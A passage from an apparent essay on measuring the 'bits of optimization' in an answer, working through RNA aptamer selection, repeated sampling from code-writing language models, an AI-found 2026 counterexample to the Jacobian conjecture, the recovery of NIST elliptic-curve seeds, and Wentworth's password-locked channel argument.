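Tenfold tighter binding took about 10 more bits. That is equivalent to fixing five more positions, and it makes a structure about 1,000 times rarer among random sequences. At that rate, the strongest of the eleven would be nearly a billion times rarer than the weakest.

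A pair of RNA molecules that join other RNA strands together showed the same relationship, so it may hold for more than one task. Another comparison fits less well. *Solution structure of an informationally complex high-affinity RNA aptamer to GTP* reports about 45 bits for one of the GTP binders and about 35 for a well-known ATP binder. The GTP binder holds its target 80 times more tightly, which should take 19 more bits at the usual rate, but the difference is only 10. The two molecules have different targets, so this doesn't refute the trend, but it suggests that a rate measured on one task may be wrong for another.

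Counting from mutated copies finds only the relatives of a molecule already known to work, but bits of optimization depend on everything that does at least as well, including molecules with a completely different structure. Suppose a given structure turns up once in 2^60 random sequences, but 2^15 equally rare structures would work. Then one in 2^45 random sequences works, and the right score is 45 bits instead of 60.

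Something like this probably happened with the GTP binders. Carothers and Szostak calculated that several of the eleven were so rare that the starting pool of about 5 × 10^14 molecules was extremely unlikely to contain them. They suggest that a very large number of complex structures can bind GTP, so the pool was likely to contain a few even though each one was improbable.

| Answer | Answer length in bits | Bits of optimization | Source of the estimate |
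|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-letter fire message | 47 | 37 | A guess at the number of strings that work |
| Avida program of 300 instructions that performs any operation | 1,410 | 10 | Tests of random programs |
| Protein of 80 amino acids that binds ATP | 346 | 37 | Selection from 6 trillion random proteins |
| RNA of 41 nucleotides that binds GTP | 82 | 45 at most | Mutated copies of one winner |

The fire message and the protein have the same score, even though any child could write the message and the protein took a laboratory and eighteen rounds of selection, including the rounds that improved it. The equal scores are correct as comparisons with random strings, but a child doesn't write by producing strings at random.

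The GTP experiment directly tested how much the comparison matters. Half of the pool was entirely random, while the other half had a ready-made hairpin, a short stretch of RNA folded back on itself, with 26 random nucleotides on each side. Chemists already knew that working RNA molecules often contain such shapes. Seven of the eleven GTP binders came from the half with the hairpin, including six of the seven strongest.

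Carothers and Szostak describe the information in the hairpin as "pre-paid". They estimate that it made strong binders 250 to 1,000 times more likely, so the same molecule scores 8 to 10 bits less against the hairpin library than against the fully random one. This puts a number on the kind of difference that separates picking alloys at random from asking a metallurgist. A plausible head start may also give no advantage. In another experiment they describe, chemists built a known ATP binder into a library in the hope of finding RNA molecules that use ATP to drive a reaction, but the library was no better a source of them than random sequences.

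### Repeated answers from a language model

A language model can serve as the sampler for questions in words or code. It normally generates each fragment of text partly at random, so asking it the same question many times produces many different answers. Those answers can be the reference distribution for scoring a stronger system's answer.

Let p be the chance that one answer from the weaker model passes a test. A passing answer then has −log2(p) bits of optimization relative to that model. If the model passes once in n tries on average, p is 1/n and a passing answer has log2(n) bits. A task that the model solves once in 1,000 tries therefore gives about 10 bits, the same as the three-digit lock.

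A success rate of one in 1,000 is an average, so 1,000 tries may not produce a success. If p is the chance of success on each try, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is one in 1,000, that chance is 50 per cent after 693 tries, 63 per cent after 1,000 and 95 per cent after about 3,000.

The formula also gives the reader's gain for someone who has the weaker model. With one try, that person gains 10 bits from an oracle's correct answer. With 1,000 tries and a reliable test, their baseline chance of success is already 63 per cent, so the gain is only 0.7 bits.

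Here p is the total probability of all answers that pass. A model might have one chance in 10^30 of writing a particular program word for word, but one chance in 1,000 of writing some program that works. Using the first figure would give about 100 bits, most of them for variable names and layout. This is the same mistake as counting only one family of RNA.

An average score over many tasks also doesn't show how often a model solves each one. A model that scores 50 per cent on a set of programming tasks might solve each task half the time, in which case every correct answer is worth 1 bit. Or it might solve half of the tasks every time and never solve the others. With eight tries per task, the first model would reach 99.6 per cent and the second would stay at 50, so measuring how accuracy rises with the number of tries can distinguish the two cases.

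Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026), in *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, measured this for Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of language models that write programs. They generated 50 programs for each task in four collections of programming problems, then calculated the accuracy that fewer tries would have given. For each task, they ran the candidate programs on visible tests and chose the passing program to which the model had assigned the highest average probability. They counted it as correct if it passed separate hidden tests.

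They compared eight tries from a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) with a single try from one with 32 billion. On one collection of tasks, the smaller model solved 77.8 per cent and the larger 77.9. The smaller model did better on the other three, with 89.4 against 85.1 per cent, 27.5 against 27.1, and 62.7 against 56.6. Choosing one candidate from eight takes 3 bits, so on these tasks a 3-bit choice made up for having less than a quarter of the parameters. Even with that choice, a model with 3 billion parameters did worse than the largest model on two of the four collections.

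Eight tries from the 7-billion-parameter model also ran 1.3 to 5.9 times faster on an Nvidia chip than one try from the larger model, and used about a quarter of the memory. A single answer from the larger model therefore adds little for someone who has the smaller model and good tests, but programming is unusual in having tests that are easy to run.

### Where sampling breaks down

When the models in this experiment had no outside tests, they had to write their own. Galanti and his colleagues sort the failures by cause: the model may produce no correct program, the tests may not distinguish correct programs from wrong ones, or the selection rule may choose badly. In BigCodeBench, one of the four collections, weak tests were the main problem.

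A weak test gives an answer too low a score. If one program in every 1,000 is correct but nine wrong ones also pass, the measured share is one in 100, and the score falls from 10 bits to 6.6. There is no easy way to test plans for Wentworth's garage fusion generator. Someone would have to build machines from thousands of candidate plans, and finding out which ones work might be as dangerous as having the plans.

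Even a perfect test gives little information when successes are rare. With 50 tries per task, Galanti's experiment couldn't measure scores much above log2(50), about 5.6 bits. On LiveCodeBench, another of the four collections, some tasks had no correct program even after many tries.

A run of failures sets only a lower limit on the number of bits. If the true share of successes were 3 in 1,000, the chance of 1,000 failures in a row would be about 5 per cent, so after 1,000 failures we can reasonably say that the target is at least log2(1,000/3), or 8.4 bits. A single success in 1,000 tries narrows the estimate only to between about 7.5 and 15 bits. With 100 successes in 100,000 tries, the range is 9.7 to 10.3 bits.

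Chemists can find much rarer targets because one wash of a column tests trillions of molecules at once. The largest libraries contain about 10^16 sequences, enough to find a single example of a 53-bit target. Methods that examine molecules one at a time can test far fewer. Carothers and Szostak put the comfortable limit for machines that sort tiny beads or droplets at about 10^7, or 23 bits.

Language models also have to write their answers one at a time, though many copies can work in parallel. At one answer a second, a single copy would take about 4,400 years on average to hit a 37-bit target, and a thousand copies would take more than four years. The designs that people worry about most are ones a weaker model would almost never produce, and for those, sampling can give only a lower limit on the number of bits.

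When the sampling does succeed, the number of bits depends as much on the weaker model and its instructions as on the answer. A hint in the question can raise the model's success rate, as the hairpin did for RNA. If the rate rises from one in 1,000 to one in ten, the same answer drops from 10 bits to 3.3. The randomness setting matters too. With no randomness, the model gives the same answer every time, so the measured success rate is either zero or 100%.

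A better model also changes the score. A program that scores 10 bits relative to one model scores almost zero relative to a successor that writes a working version nearly every time. Anyone who blocked an oracle's answers above some number of bits would therefore have to measure again whenever readers got access to a better model.

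## A one-line answer: the 2026 counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture

Sampling stops being useful when correct answers are too rare to turn up, however easy they are to test. In July 2026 an AI model found such an answer, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dated from 1939. The counterexample is one line of algebra that anyone can check in minutes.

### What the conjecture said

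A polynomial map turns a list of numbers into another list of the same length by adding, subtracting and multiplying. For example, one map turns (x, y) into (x, y + x²). Anyone given the output (3, 11) can work out that x is 3, so y is 11 − 9, or 2. The reverse rule, which turns (x, y) into (x, y − x²), is also a polynomial map. Other maps have no reverse. Squaring sends both 2 and −2 to 4, so a 4 could have come from either.

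The Jacobian determinant can help detect such merging. It is the factor by which the map multiplies the volume of a tiny region around each point, with a minus sign if the region comes out as a mirror image. For squaring, it is 2x, which is zero at 0, where the map folds the number line in half. Around any point where the determinant isn't zero, there is a small region in which no two points merge.

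The Jacobian conjecture said that if a polynomial map's Jacobian determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map has a polynomial inverse. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, describes this as a claim that local invertibility implies global invertibility. Maps in general can be locally invertible without being globally invertible. On the spiral ramp of a car park, for example, neighbouring spaces always have different positions on a plan drawn from above, but a space on the second floor can lie directly over one on the first. The conjecture said that this could not happen for a polynomial map with a nonzero constant determinant.

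Ludwig Kraus stated the two-dimensional version in 1884 and Ott-Heinrich Keller extended it to any number of dimensions in 1939, according to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. The famous mathematicians Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner each claimed a proof that contained a subtle error. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) lists partial results that are sound. The conjecture holds in any dimension if no term has degree above 2 (a term's degree is the sum of its powers), and in two dimensions up to degree 100.

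### The map and the check

On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, wrote on X: "hello there the jacobian conjecture is false". Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reproduces the post. In it he thanked Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago for suggesting the problem, and Anthropic's language model Claude Fable 5 for working on it during the World Cup final. The post also contained the counterexample, which turns (x, y, z) into three outputs:

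- first output: (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- second output: y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- third output: 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere. This is easy to see near the origin, where y² and the terms with more than one letter are negligible and the map is roughly (z, y, 2x). It swaps two axes, which gives a mirror image, and doubles one length. Checking every other point takes some routine algebra.

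Checking that three inputs share an output takes only arithmetic. The input (0, 0, −1/4) gives (−1/4, 0, 0), because every term containing x or y is zero. For the input (1, −3/2, 13/2), both 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy equal −1/2, so the first coordinate of the output is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, and the other two are zero. Changing the signs of x and y gives a third input, (−1, 3/2, 13/2), with the same output. An inverse map would have to send (−1/4, 0, 0) back to all three inputs, so none exists.

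Mathematicians also checked the result with proof assistants, programs that verify every logical step. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London said that a check in one of them, Lean, was complete by the time he woke up the next morning (Roytburg, 2026, *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*). Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) independently checked the result in another, Isabelle, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They proved that the map's determinant is −2, that the three inputs share an output and that no polynomial map reverses it. They also proved that the conjecture fails in every dimension above three, since adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged does not affect the determinant, and the three inputs still share an output.

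Their proof doesn't cover the two-dimensional case, which was still open in November 2026, according to *Ramification divisors and twisted Nambu brackets of Keller maps* (2026).

### Counting coefficients and counting characters

The size of the target depends on what the map is compared with. The bit counts below are original arithmetic, not published estimates.

The first comparison is with every map of the same general kind. The highest-degree term in the counterexample is x³y³z, whose powers add up to seven. A polynomial of degree seven in three variables has 120 coefficients, one for each allowed combination of powers, so three polynomials have 360. The largest coefficient in the expanded map is 12. If each coefficient is a whole number from −12 to 12, it has 25 possible values. There are about 10^503 such maps, and picking out one takes 360 × log2(25), or about 1,670, bits (own arithmetic).

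This is a ceiling on the bits of optimization, because other lists also work. Adding a constant to an output changes neither the determinant nor which inputs share an output. The three constants in Alpöge's map are all zero, and replacing them with any of the 25 permitted values gives 15,625 counterexamples, which lowers the ceiling by about 14 bits. *Ramification divisors and twisted Nambu brackets of Keller maps* notes that combining the map with any reversible polynomial map of constant determinant, before or after, gives another counterexample. Some of these will have coefficients in the permitted range. The day after the announcement, a mathematician named Gallagher published an infinite family of counterexamples of a different type, in which a typical output can have any number of inputs from three upwards. Nobody knows how many of the 10^503 lists work, so the true score is below 1,670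 by an unknown amount.

The score also depends on restricting the coefficients to whole numbers. If they could be any real numbers, maps with a constant determinant would make up 0% of the possibilities, and the score would be infinite.

The second comparison is with text. Without spaces, and with a caret to mark each power, the three formulas and the commas between them take 67 characters. They use 19 symbols: ten digits, three letters, plus, minus, the caret, two brackets and the comma. Writing the map in this code takes 67 × log2(19) bits, or about 285 (own arithmetic). New Scientist counted 216 characters for the counterexample, according to an excerpt on Human Progress, but the post was less compact.

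The answer is 285 bits long. That is also the most bits of optimization it can contain relative to random strings of 67 of these symbols, because at least one such string works. Other strings of the same length also work, and you can get them by exchanging the letters x, y and z, listing the outputs in a different order or writing xy + 1 for 1 + xy.

The second ceiling is so much lower because the notation suits the map. The expression 1 + xy appears three times and 4 + 3xy twice, and brackets let a short string describe a pattern that affects many coefficients. Most of the 10^503 lists have no such pattern and would need far more than 67 characters.

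### Why brute force looked hopeless

A computer could test one list of coefficients quickly, but Tao gives a reason to expect that trying lists at random would fail. Each term of the determinant is a product of three derivatives of degree up to six, so the determinant can have degree 18. A polynomial of degree 18 in three variables has 1,330 coefficients, and for the determinant to be constant, the 1,329 other than the constant term must all be zero (Tao gives 1,299, apparently an arithmetic slip). He compares this with the 120 adjustable coefficients of a polynomial of degree seven. Even all three polynomials together have only 360, and a system with so many more equations than unknowns usually has no solution.

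Maps with a Jacobian determinant of 1 are easy to write down. One is (x, y + x², z + xy), and anyone can make thousands more by combining simple steps like it. But each step is invertible, so the combined map is too. Maps that send different points to the same place are also easy to write. According to Monash Lens, the difficulty was getting both properties in one map.

Nobody outside Anthropic knows how Fable searched. Alpöge didn't initially release the prompt or the model's output. *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (Anthropic, 2026), an August post about another mathematical result, adds in a footnote that the prompt included encouragement, similar to the "keep going" messages that Anthropic staff sent Claude during work on the Riemann hypothesis. The objection that Yudkowsky's measure leaves out effort applies in full, because Fable might have found the same 67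 characters after a thousand failed attempts or through one good idea.

The finished line still contains the result of a search that people had not completed in 87 years. How impressive that is depends on how hard they were looking. According to the New Scientist excerpt, academics had spent decades trying to prove the conjecture, and someone writing a proof isn't searching for a counterexample. A week before the Jacobian result, AI had settled a 60-year-old question of Alexander Grothendieck's, also by finding a counterexample. *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (Buzzard, 2026) reports that one of Buzzard's colleagues said an example so easy to find only showed how little time people had spent on the problem. Buzzard, who had once spent a week on the question himself, took this as denial.

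The 87 years also give a rough lower limit on the reader's gain. If mathematicians had had more than about a 3.4 per cent chance of finding a counterexample in any one year, 87 failures in a row would have been less than 5 per cent likely. If 3.4 per cent is the highest plausible baseline for one more year of unaided work, the map gave its readers at least 4.9 bits (own arithmetic). This assumes that the chance was the same every year, but by July 2026 many mathematicians had powerful AI models of their own, so the chance that someone else would soon have found a counterexample may have been much higher.

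### How background knowledge shrinks the count

A searcher who knew something about the answer would have had fewer possibilities to search. One useful property is the map's symmetry: doubling x, halving y and quartering z doubles the third output, halves the second and quarters the first, and the same pattern holds for any other factor. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen proved in *Jacobian Conjecture* that this symmetry and two further conditions determine exactly which terms appear in the map. One is that no term contains z squared or a higher power of z. The other fixes the form of a highest-degree term in each output.

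The map has only 16 terms, so 344 of the 360 coefficients are zero. Someone who knew which 16 terms to use would have had to choose each coefficient from 25 values, which amounts to about 74 bits in all. The determinant would also have been much easier to control, because the symmetry rules out most of the terms that could appear in it and leaves at most 18 conditions instead of 1,329 (both figures are this report's own arithmetic). But Zepeda-Rodriguez and his colleagues couldn't explain the values of the coefficients, and they found their two extra conditions by studying the finished map.

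Tao's explanation goes much further. It starts from multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. The product doesn't determine the factors. For example, the linear factor of (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) can be t − 1, t − 2 or t − 3, each paired with a different quadratic. Multiplication therefore sends three inputs to the same output, as the counterexample does.

Next, to give nearby inputs different outputs, Tao imposes a condition that prevents the linear polynomial from sharing a root (a value at which a polynomial is zero) with the quadratic. A small change in the cubic then moves its roots only slightly, and it remains clear which root came from the linear factor.

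The last step reduces the problem from four dimensions to three. The linear polynomial has two coefficients and the quadratic has three, but the condition on the roots removes one degree of freedom and leaves four. A cubic also has four coefficients. Tao fixes one combination of them, which confines the cubics to a flat three-dimensional slice called a hyperplane. The pairs of factors whose products lie in this slice form a curved three-dimensional space. If a polynomial change of coordinates can flatten that space, the result is a counterexample.

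Ignoring changes that make no difference, there are only three classes of hyperplane to try, corresponding to cubics with three different roots, two equal roots or three equal roots. The construction works for the class with two equal roots. Choosing that class from the three takes log2(3), or about 1.6, bits (own arithmetic). Tao verified by calculation that the space straightens out, but he has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation.

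His formulas also explain the collision. With cubics written in s and t, the output (−1/4, 0, 0) represents s²t − t³/4, which factors as t(s − t/2)(s + t/2). Each of the three inputs that share this output corresponds to choosing a different factor as the linear polynomial.

| What the answer chooses among | What the searcher already has | Bits (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of 360 coefficients | Degree of seven or less; whole numbers from −12 to 12 | 1,670 at most |
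| Strings of 67 characters | The notation and the length | 285 at most |
| Values for 16 coefficients | The list of terms that appear | 74 at most |
| Three classes of hyperplane | Tao's whole construction | 1.6 |

The last figure, 1.6 bits, could be calculated only in hindsight. Tao wrote two days after the announcement and was reorganizing an explanation that others had worked out from the map. Before that, nobody knew that the problem came down to three classes of hyperplane. The figure also leaves out the decisions to multiply polynomials, to use a linear and a quadratic one, to separate their roots and to take a slice. Chemists called the information in a ready-made RNA hairpin "pre-paid", and here the setup already contains almost all the information in the answer. A mathematician with Tao's setup could have tried all three classes, so being told the right one would only have saved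 some work.

Van den Essen (2026), who had worked on the conjecture since 1985, gives a different route from Tao's in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. He wanted to know how someone could have found the map without AI. He starts from the fact that no output of a reversible polynomial map can be a product of simpler polynomials, so a map with a constant determinant and an output that factors must be a counterexample. The third output of Alpöge's map factors into x and 2 − 3xy − x²z.

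Van den Essen therefore fixed the third output as x + x²y + x³z, which also factors, and assumed that the other two contained z only to the first power. He then eliminated the unwanted terms of the determinant, first those with z², then those with z, then the rest, choosing the simplest option whenever he had a choice. This left one unknown number, and a quadratic equation gave its value as −2/3. The result was Alpöge's map with its variables rescaled.

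The derivation uses only elementary algebra, which suggests that people could have found the counterexample long ago. But van den Essen already had Alpöge's map when he chose his third output. He admits he had thought it too much to hope that an even simpler polynomial, x + x²y, could be part of a counterexample, but he later found that it can.

In *How to Get a Fable CoT for the Jacobian Conjecture Refutation*, SonOfLilit informally tested what hints alone could do. SonOfLilit showed the map to one copy of Claude Fable and asked it for guidance that didn't give the answer away. A second copy, which had not seen the map, tried to follow the guidance. SonOfLilit, who isn't a mathematician, removed details when the task was too easy and added hints when the second copy got stuck. The hints included searching in three dimensions instead of two, and looking for a map that merges inputs in threes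 instead of pairs. The second copy eventually found a counterexample. SonOfLilit didn't compare this with runs without hints, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the search the hints replaced.

### The word "false" and the map

"Is the Jacobian conjecture true?" is a factual question with two possible answers, like the one about tin and iron. Alpöge settled it with a construction, and the same 67 characters also answer the design question of how to write down a polynomial map that has a constant determinant and sends two points to the same point. Rewording can turn a design question into a factual one, but this question was already factual without any rewording, and the answer still contained a design.

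Suppose that an oracle had given only the word "false". With two permitted answers, the answer would be 1 bit long. A mathematician who thought the conjecture 90 per cent likely to be true, but trusted the oracle completely, would have raised their probability that it was false from 10 per cent to 100 per cent, a gain of 3.3 bits (own arithmetic). They would have had no way to check the answer, and they wouldn't have known whether the conjecture failed in three dimensions or only in three thousand.

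A reader can check the map without trusting its source. Buzzard makes a similar point about an AI tool that was checking a document for him. The tool produced an example that proved an argument wrong, which he considered a much more powerful statement than a report that it couldn't follow the argument.

The map also gave people something to study, whereas the word "false" could only have encouraged them to look for further results. Gallagher's infinite family appeared within a day. By 23 July, Speyer had traced the merging to the tangent lines of a plane curve, several of which pass through a typical point. Gao extended that idea to higher dimensions and built examples in four and five dimensions that are not just three-dimensional ones with unchanged coordinates added.

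Some mathematicians were still disappointed. Mathew told Fortune that one could check the answer, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story." Andrew Blumberg of Columbia University imagined Moses coming down the mountain with a tablet that said only that cancer can be cured. He wanted to learn something from an answer, Smithsonian Magazine reports. The comparison fits a bare "false" better than it fits the map, since people had worked out a good explanation from the map within four days, though the post didn't contain one.

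Knowing only that the Jacobian conjecture was false would have been valuable, and the best evidence for this comes from a related problem, the Gaussian Moments Conjecture. It concerns polynomials in random variables that follow the bell curve. The conjecture is that if every power of one polynomial averages to zero, then those powers multiplied by any second polynomial also average to zero once the power is high enough. Mathematicians had already proved that if this held for every number of variables, the Jacobian conjecture would be true. Because the Jacobian conjecture was false, the Gaussian one had to fail too, for some unknown number of variables.

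Long (2026, *Small Counterexamples to the Gaussian Moments Conjecture*) told ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro that the Jacobian conjecture had a counterexample and asked whether the Gaussian moments conjecture might also have a small one. With no further help, the model constructed one in four variables. Given that example, Claude Fable 5 found another in three. Neither construction used any feature of Alpöge's map. Long also followed the map through the known chain of proofs, but this showed only that the Gaussian conjecture fails in 158 variables and did not give the polynomials that break it. *Counterexamples to the xz-Conjecture and the Mathieu Conjecture for SU(2)* (2026) describes further work with the same ChatGPT model that refuted two more related conjectures.

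So the verdict was more useful than the construction for this neighbouring problem. It probably helped by making a counterexample seem worth looking for, though Long also told the model which conjecture to attack and suggested that a small example might exist. Nobody reports asking the model the same question without the news, so the model might have succeeded anyway. The news was also unusually credible because Alpöge had published the map with it.

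## Passwords and seeds: narrow answers that contain no design

In October 2026, three months after the Jacobian counterexample, an AI model found another short answer that anyone can check. The answer showed where some numbers used in internet security had come from, which had been a puzzle for about 25 years. It did not describe anything that could be built.

### Where the curve seeds came from

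When a browser connects to a bank, the bank's computer proves its identity with a digital signature. Many of these signatures rely on an elliptic curve, an equation whose solutions combine in a way that is easy to calculate and very hard to undo. In 2000, NIST, the US standards agency, published a set of curves for signatures. Each came with a number called a seed, which the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied. A hash function scrambles the seed, and the result fixes part of the curve's equation.

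Unlike passwords, the seeds are public. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) prints the seed for P-256, one of the most widely used curves. It has 40 hexadecimal digits of 4 bits each, or 160 bits in total. The NSA never explained how it chose the seeds. Some people suspected that it had tried seed after seed until one produced a curve with a weakness that nobody else knew about.

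Jerry Solinas of the NSA remembered making the seeds by hashing a joke sentence, something like "Jerry deserves a raise." He had lost the exact words, and none of his later guesses matched. He died in early 2023. In *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda then offered $12,288 for the sentences, or triple that if the winner gave it to charity.

An Anthropic employee asked an internal Claude model how the NSA had made the seeds, without giving it any hints, and it found the answer in under half an hour. Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026) describes the method. Claude guessed that the original program had used an ordinary random number generator from the 1990s, and it compared the seeds with 34 combinations of such generators. In several seeds, the top of every 32-bit block was zero. This pattern had a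 1 in 5,810 chance of occurring by luck and is typical of a generator called lrand48. Claude then worked out the generator's internal state from the seeds and ran it backwards to its starting value, which was the time on the computer's clock rather than a sentence.

For P-256, the clock read 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997. The program produced random bytes, tried each group of 20 as a seed, and rejected those that produced unusable curves. The 1,842nd group became the P-256 seed.

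Valsorda reports in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026) that he wrote his own version of the program and it reproduced the published seeds. Luck can't plausibly explain the match. Suppose a searcher allows all 34 combinations of generators, any second of 1997 or 1998 as the starting time, and any of the first 8,192 groups after it. That makes about 18 trillion recipes, or 2^44. There are 2^160 possible seeds, so the chance that any of these recipes would produce the P-256 seed by accident is one in 2^116, or about one in 10^35. ENTER.CO's *Curvas ECDSA* reports ten complete matches of this kind.

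### What the seeds were narrow about

The correct recipe is one of 2^44 possibilities, so it scores 44 bits against that list. The protein that binds ATP scored only 37 bits against random chains of amino acids, even though it works in a test tube. The recipe records what a computer did one day in 1997, and running it only produces a number that has been in print since 2000.

Anthropic told readers that they didn't need to do anything differently because of the discovery. Its benefit was increased confidence. In *A Good Day for Cryptography*, Robinson (2026) writes that years without an explanation had made some people sceptical of the curves, and that this kind of doubt reduces trust in the systems that protect the internet. Robinson was writing for the Internet Security Research Group, the nonprofit that received the prize.

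The seed has far fewer bits of optimization as the answer to a design question, such as "Which seed gives a usable curve?" The six runs that Valsorda reproduced contain 21 usable seeds among 21,753 candidates, or about one in 1,000, so a usable seed has about 10 bits, the same as the three-digit lock. The other usable seeds would presumably have protected websites just as well. Specifying which one the NSA published takes all 160 bits, and about 150 of those describe when somebody happened to start a program.

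Bit counts were still useful here because people suspected that the seeds contained a hidden design. Someone who can choose among 2^k seeds can expect to find a weak curve only if at least about one curve in 2^k is weak. Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes had used this kind of reasoning in the NSA's favour, arguing that weak curves would have to be so common that outsiders would probably have discovered them already.

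In 2017 two other cryptographers, Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange, described a technique that could have used 70 bits of freedom in the choice of seed to reach a hypothetical class of weak curves. Valsorda calculates that the NSA had barely 30 bits, even if it could have started the program at any second in 1997 or 1998 and picked any of the first 16 usable curves. 2^30 possibilities are about a trillionth of 2^70. A seed made from a joke sentence would have been less reassuring, because a determined designer could have tried many jokes.

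Eleven of the 21 usable seeds never appeared in the standards, and nobody knows why the NSA skipped them. Valsorda's allowance of 16 curves is meant to cover this. Infobae adds that the seed of another curve, B-163, doesn't fit the recipe. Even so, 30 bits of choice leave little room for a hidden design. A large number of bits doesn't prove design, however, so a seed's 160 bits don't show that anyone designed anything.

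### What a password unlocks

A password can be as arbitrary as a seed and still be very valuable to its holder. In 2024 the hardware hacker Joe Grand and a researcher called Bruno helped a man who had forgotten the 20-character password to his bitcoin wallet, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bitcoin reward offered to anyone who could break into an unpatched server*. They regained access to 43.6 bitcoin, worth about $3.5 million at the price in late October 2026. Specifying 20 random characters from the 94 on a keyboard takes 131 bits, regardless of how much the wallet holds.

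John Wentworth, who wrote the story about the fusion generator, asked how much power a small piece of knowledge can give. He conjectured that observing n more bits of its surroundings lets a system perform at most n more bits of optimization.

To make this precise, he borrowed a measure from communications engineering. Suppose a system receives a random goal and acts on it, and an onlooker who doesn't know the goal sees the outcome. The system's optimization is the number of bits the onlooker can learn about the goal when the system uses the best possible strategy. A person at a light switch has 1 bit of optimization, because the lamp shows whether they wanted light or darkness. Engineers call the same quantity channel capacity when the goal is a message and the outcome is the output of a noisy line.

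Wentworth's first example fits the conjecture. It uses XOR, an operation on two bits that gives 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. One bit is the system's action, the other is a coin toss, and the outcome is their XOR. A system that can't observe the coin gets 0 half the time whatever it does, so it has no control over the outcome and scores 0 bits of optimization. A system that observes the coin can copy it to get 0 or do the opposite to get 1, so observing one bit adds exactly one bit of optimization.

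But the conjecture is false. A counterexample is a line that can carry a million bits but is locked with a random 50-bit password. The system sends a guess at the password along with its message, and the line outputs only zeros unless the guess is right. A system that has to guess succeeds once in 2^50 attempts, so it gets an average of 2^−50 × 1,000,000 bits through per attempt, or about a billionth of a bit. A system that knows the password gets a million bits through every time, so 50 bits of observation have added nearly a million bits of optimization.

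The early bits of the password add very little optimization. Someone who knows 30 of the 50 gets through about once in a million attempts, which averages roughly 1 bit of optimization per attempt. Each further bit of the password doubles that average, and the last one adds half a million bits. Wentworth took this as a sign that one observed bit can roughly double a system's optimization, although the XOR example, which goes from 0 to 1, doesn't fit pure doubling. The amount that doubles can be arbitrarily large, so dr s could find no upper limit.

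Yudkowsky's 2008 measure ranks outcomes and scores the one that happened, whereas channel capacity needs no ranking because it reflects how many different outcomes the system could reliably choose between. Suppose the user of the line wants some message to get through and doesn't care which. One random attempt in 2^50 would succeed, so success scores 50 bits on the 2008 measure, while the capacity is still a million bits.

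An answer can also score highly on the 2008 measure when the machine that gave it has no capacity. For example, a machine might build the same excellent fusion generator whatever anyone asks it for. The generator scores very highly, but an onlooker who sees it learns nothing about the request, so the machine's capacity is zero.

If an oracle gave out the password, the answer length, the bits of optimization and the gain to a reader with one try would each be 50 bits, just as each was 10 bits for the three-digit lock. None of these figures includes the million bits. A 50-bit description of a new engine could have the same three scores.

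### Where the power comes from

One commenter felt the counterexample was a cheat. Locks give enormous leverage to anyone with the key because people build them that way, but the world as a whole doesn't seem to work like a lock. If it did, a short formula or a small gesture could have massive effects, as in magic.

The reply was that science is full of short formulas with massive effects. Maxwell's equations describe electricity and magnetism in a few lines, and knowing them lets people build electronics. The Haber process makes ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen, and knowing which catalyst to use lets people make huge amounts of food and explosives. Another participant gave the example of language models. A newly trained model isn't a very good assistant, but a fairly small amount of further optimization can turn it into one because the model already has the ability.

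The sceptic answered that these examples leave out most of the knowledge involved. A chemist who runs the Haber process also has to know that a particular tank contains the right gas at the right purity, and the more ammonia the plant makes, the more such facts the chemist needs. The fact about the catalyst summarizes many experiments, and a full account would include their results.

A related objection is that the power was already in the world. One reader of dr s's post imagined a button that opens or closes many doors at once. Pressing it only chooses between two states, and most of the optimization went into wiring the doors. Another reader imagined someone who learns the login details of the best player in an online game. The details might be 40 bits long, and the player's resources might be worth about 1,000 bits of optimization. But a person who knew nothing about the game could do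 little with the account, so the thief's knowledge of the game should be counted along with the 40 bits.

dr s had tried to make this accounting exact, and had hoped to refute the counterexample. In the resulting model, the whole world is a string of bits, and its laws are a list of simple operations that never destroy information. This matches real physics, where the basic laws also run backwards. One such operation swaps two bits if two other bits permit it, and anyone who describes it has to specify four positions in the string.

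In a world of a billion bits, each position takes about 30 bits to specify. A lock that releases a million bits needs a million swaps, each involving four positions, so describing every swap separately takes about 120 million bits. On this accounting, people always know more than they control. But the swaps all follow one pattern, so a rule for repeating the first swap across the next million bits needs only four positions and a length, or about 140 bits. Adding the password and the rule for checking it brings the total to a few hundred bits of knowledge, which is enough to control a million. dr s concluded that the counterexample stands, but only in a world already set up to allow it.

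The Haber process shows that natural facts, as well as artificial locks, can give this kind of leverage, since nobody arranged for a metal to speed up the reaction. It also supports the claim that the power was already there before the oracle answered. Suppose that a factory has everything it needs to make ammonia except the catalyst, and that only one of 1,000 candidates works. An oracle that names the catalyst gives a 10-bit answer, which lets the factory start making ammonia for fertilizer but would not let someone without a factory make any.

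The answer still matters to a reader who has the factory. Most of the power to make ammonia was in the pipes, the compressors and the chemistry, but they produced nothing without the name of the catalyst. It is reasonable to credit the factory with the ammonia, but that is no reason to worry less about what an oracle tells someone who owns a factory.

### Telling a key from a blueprint

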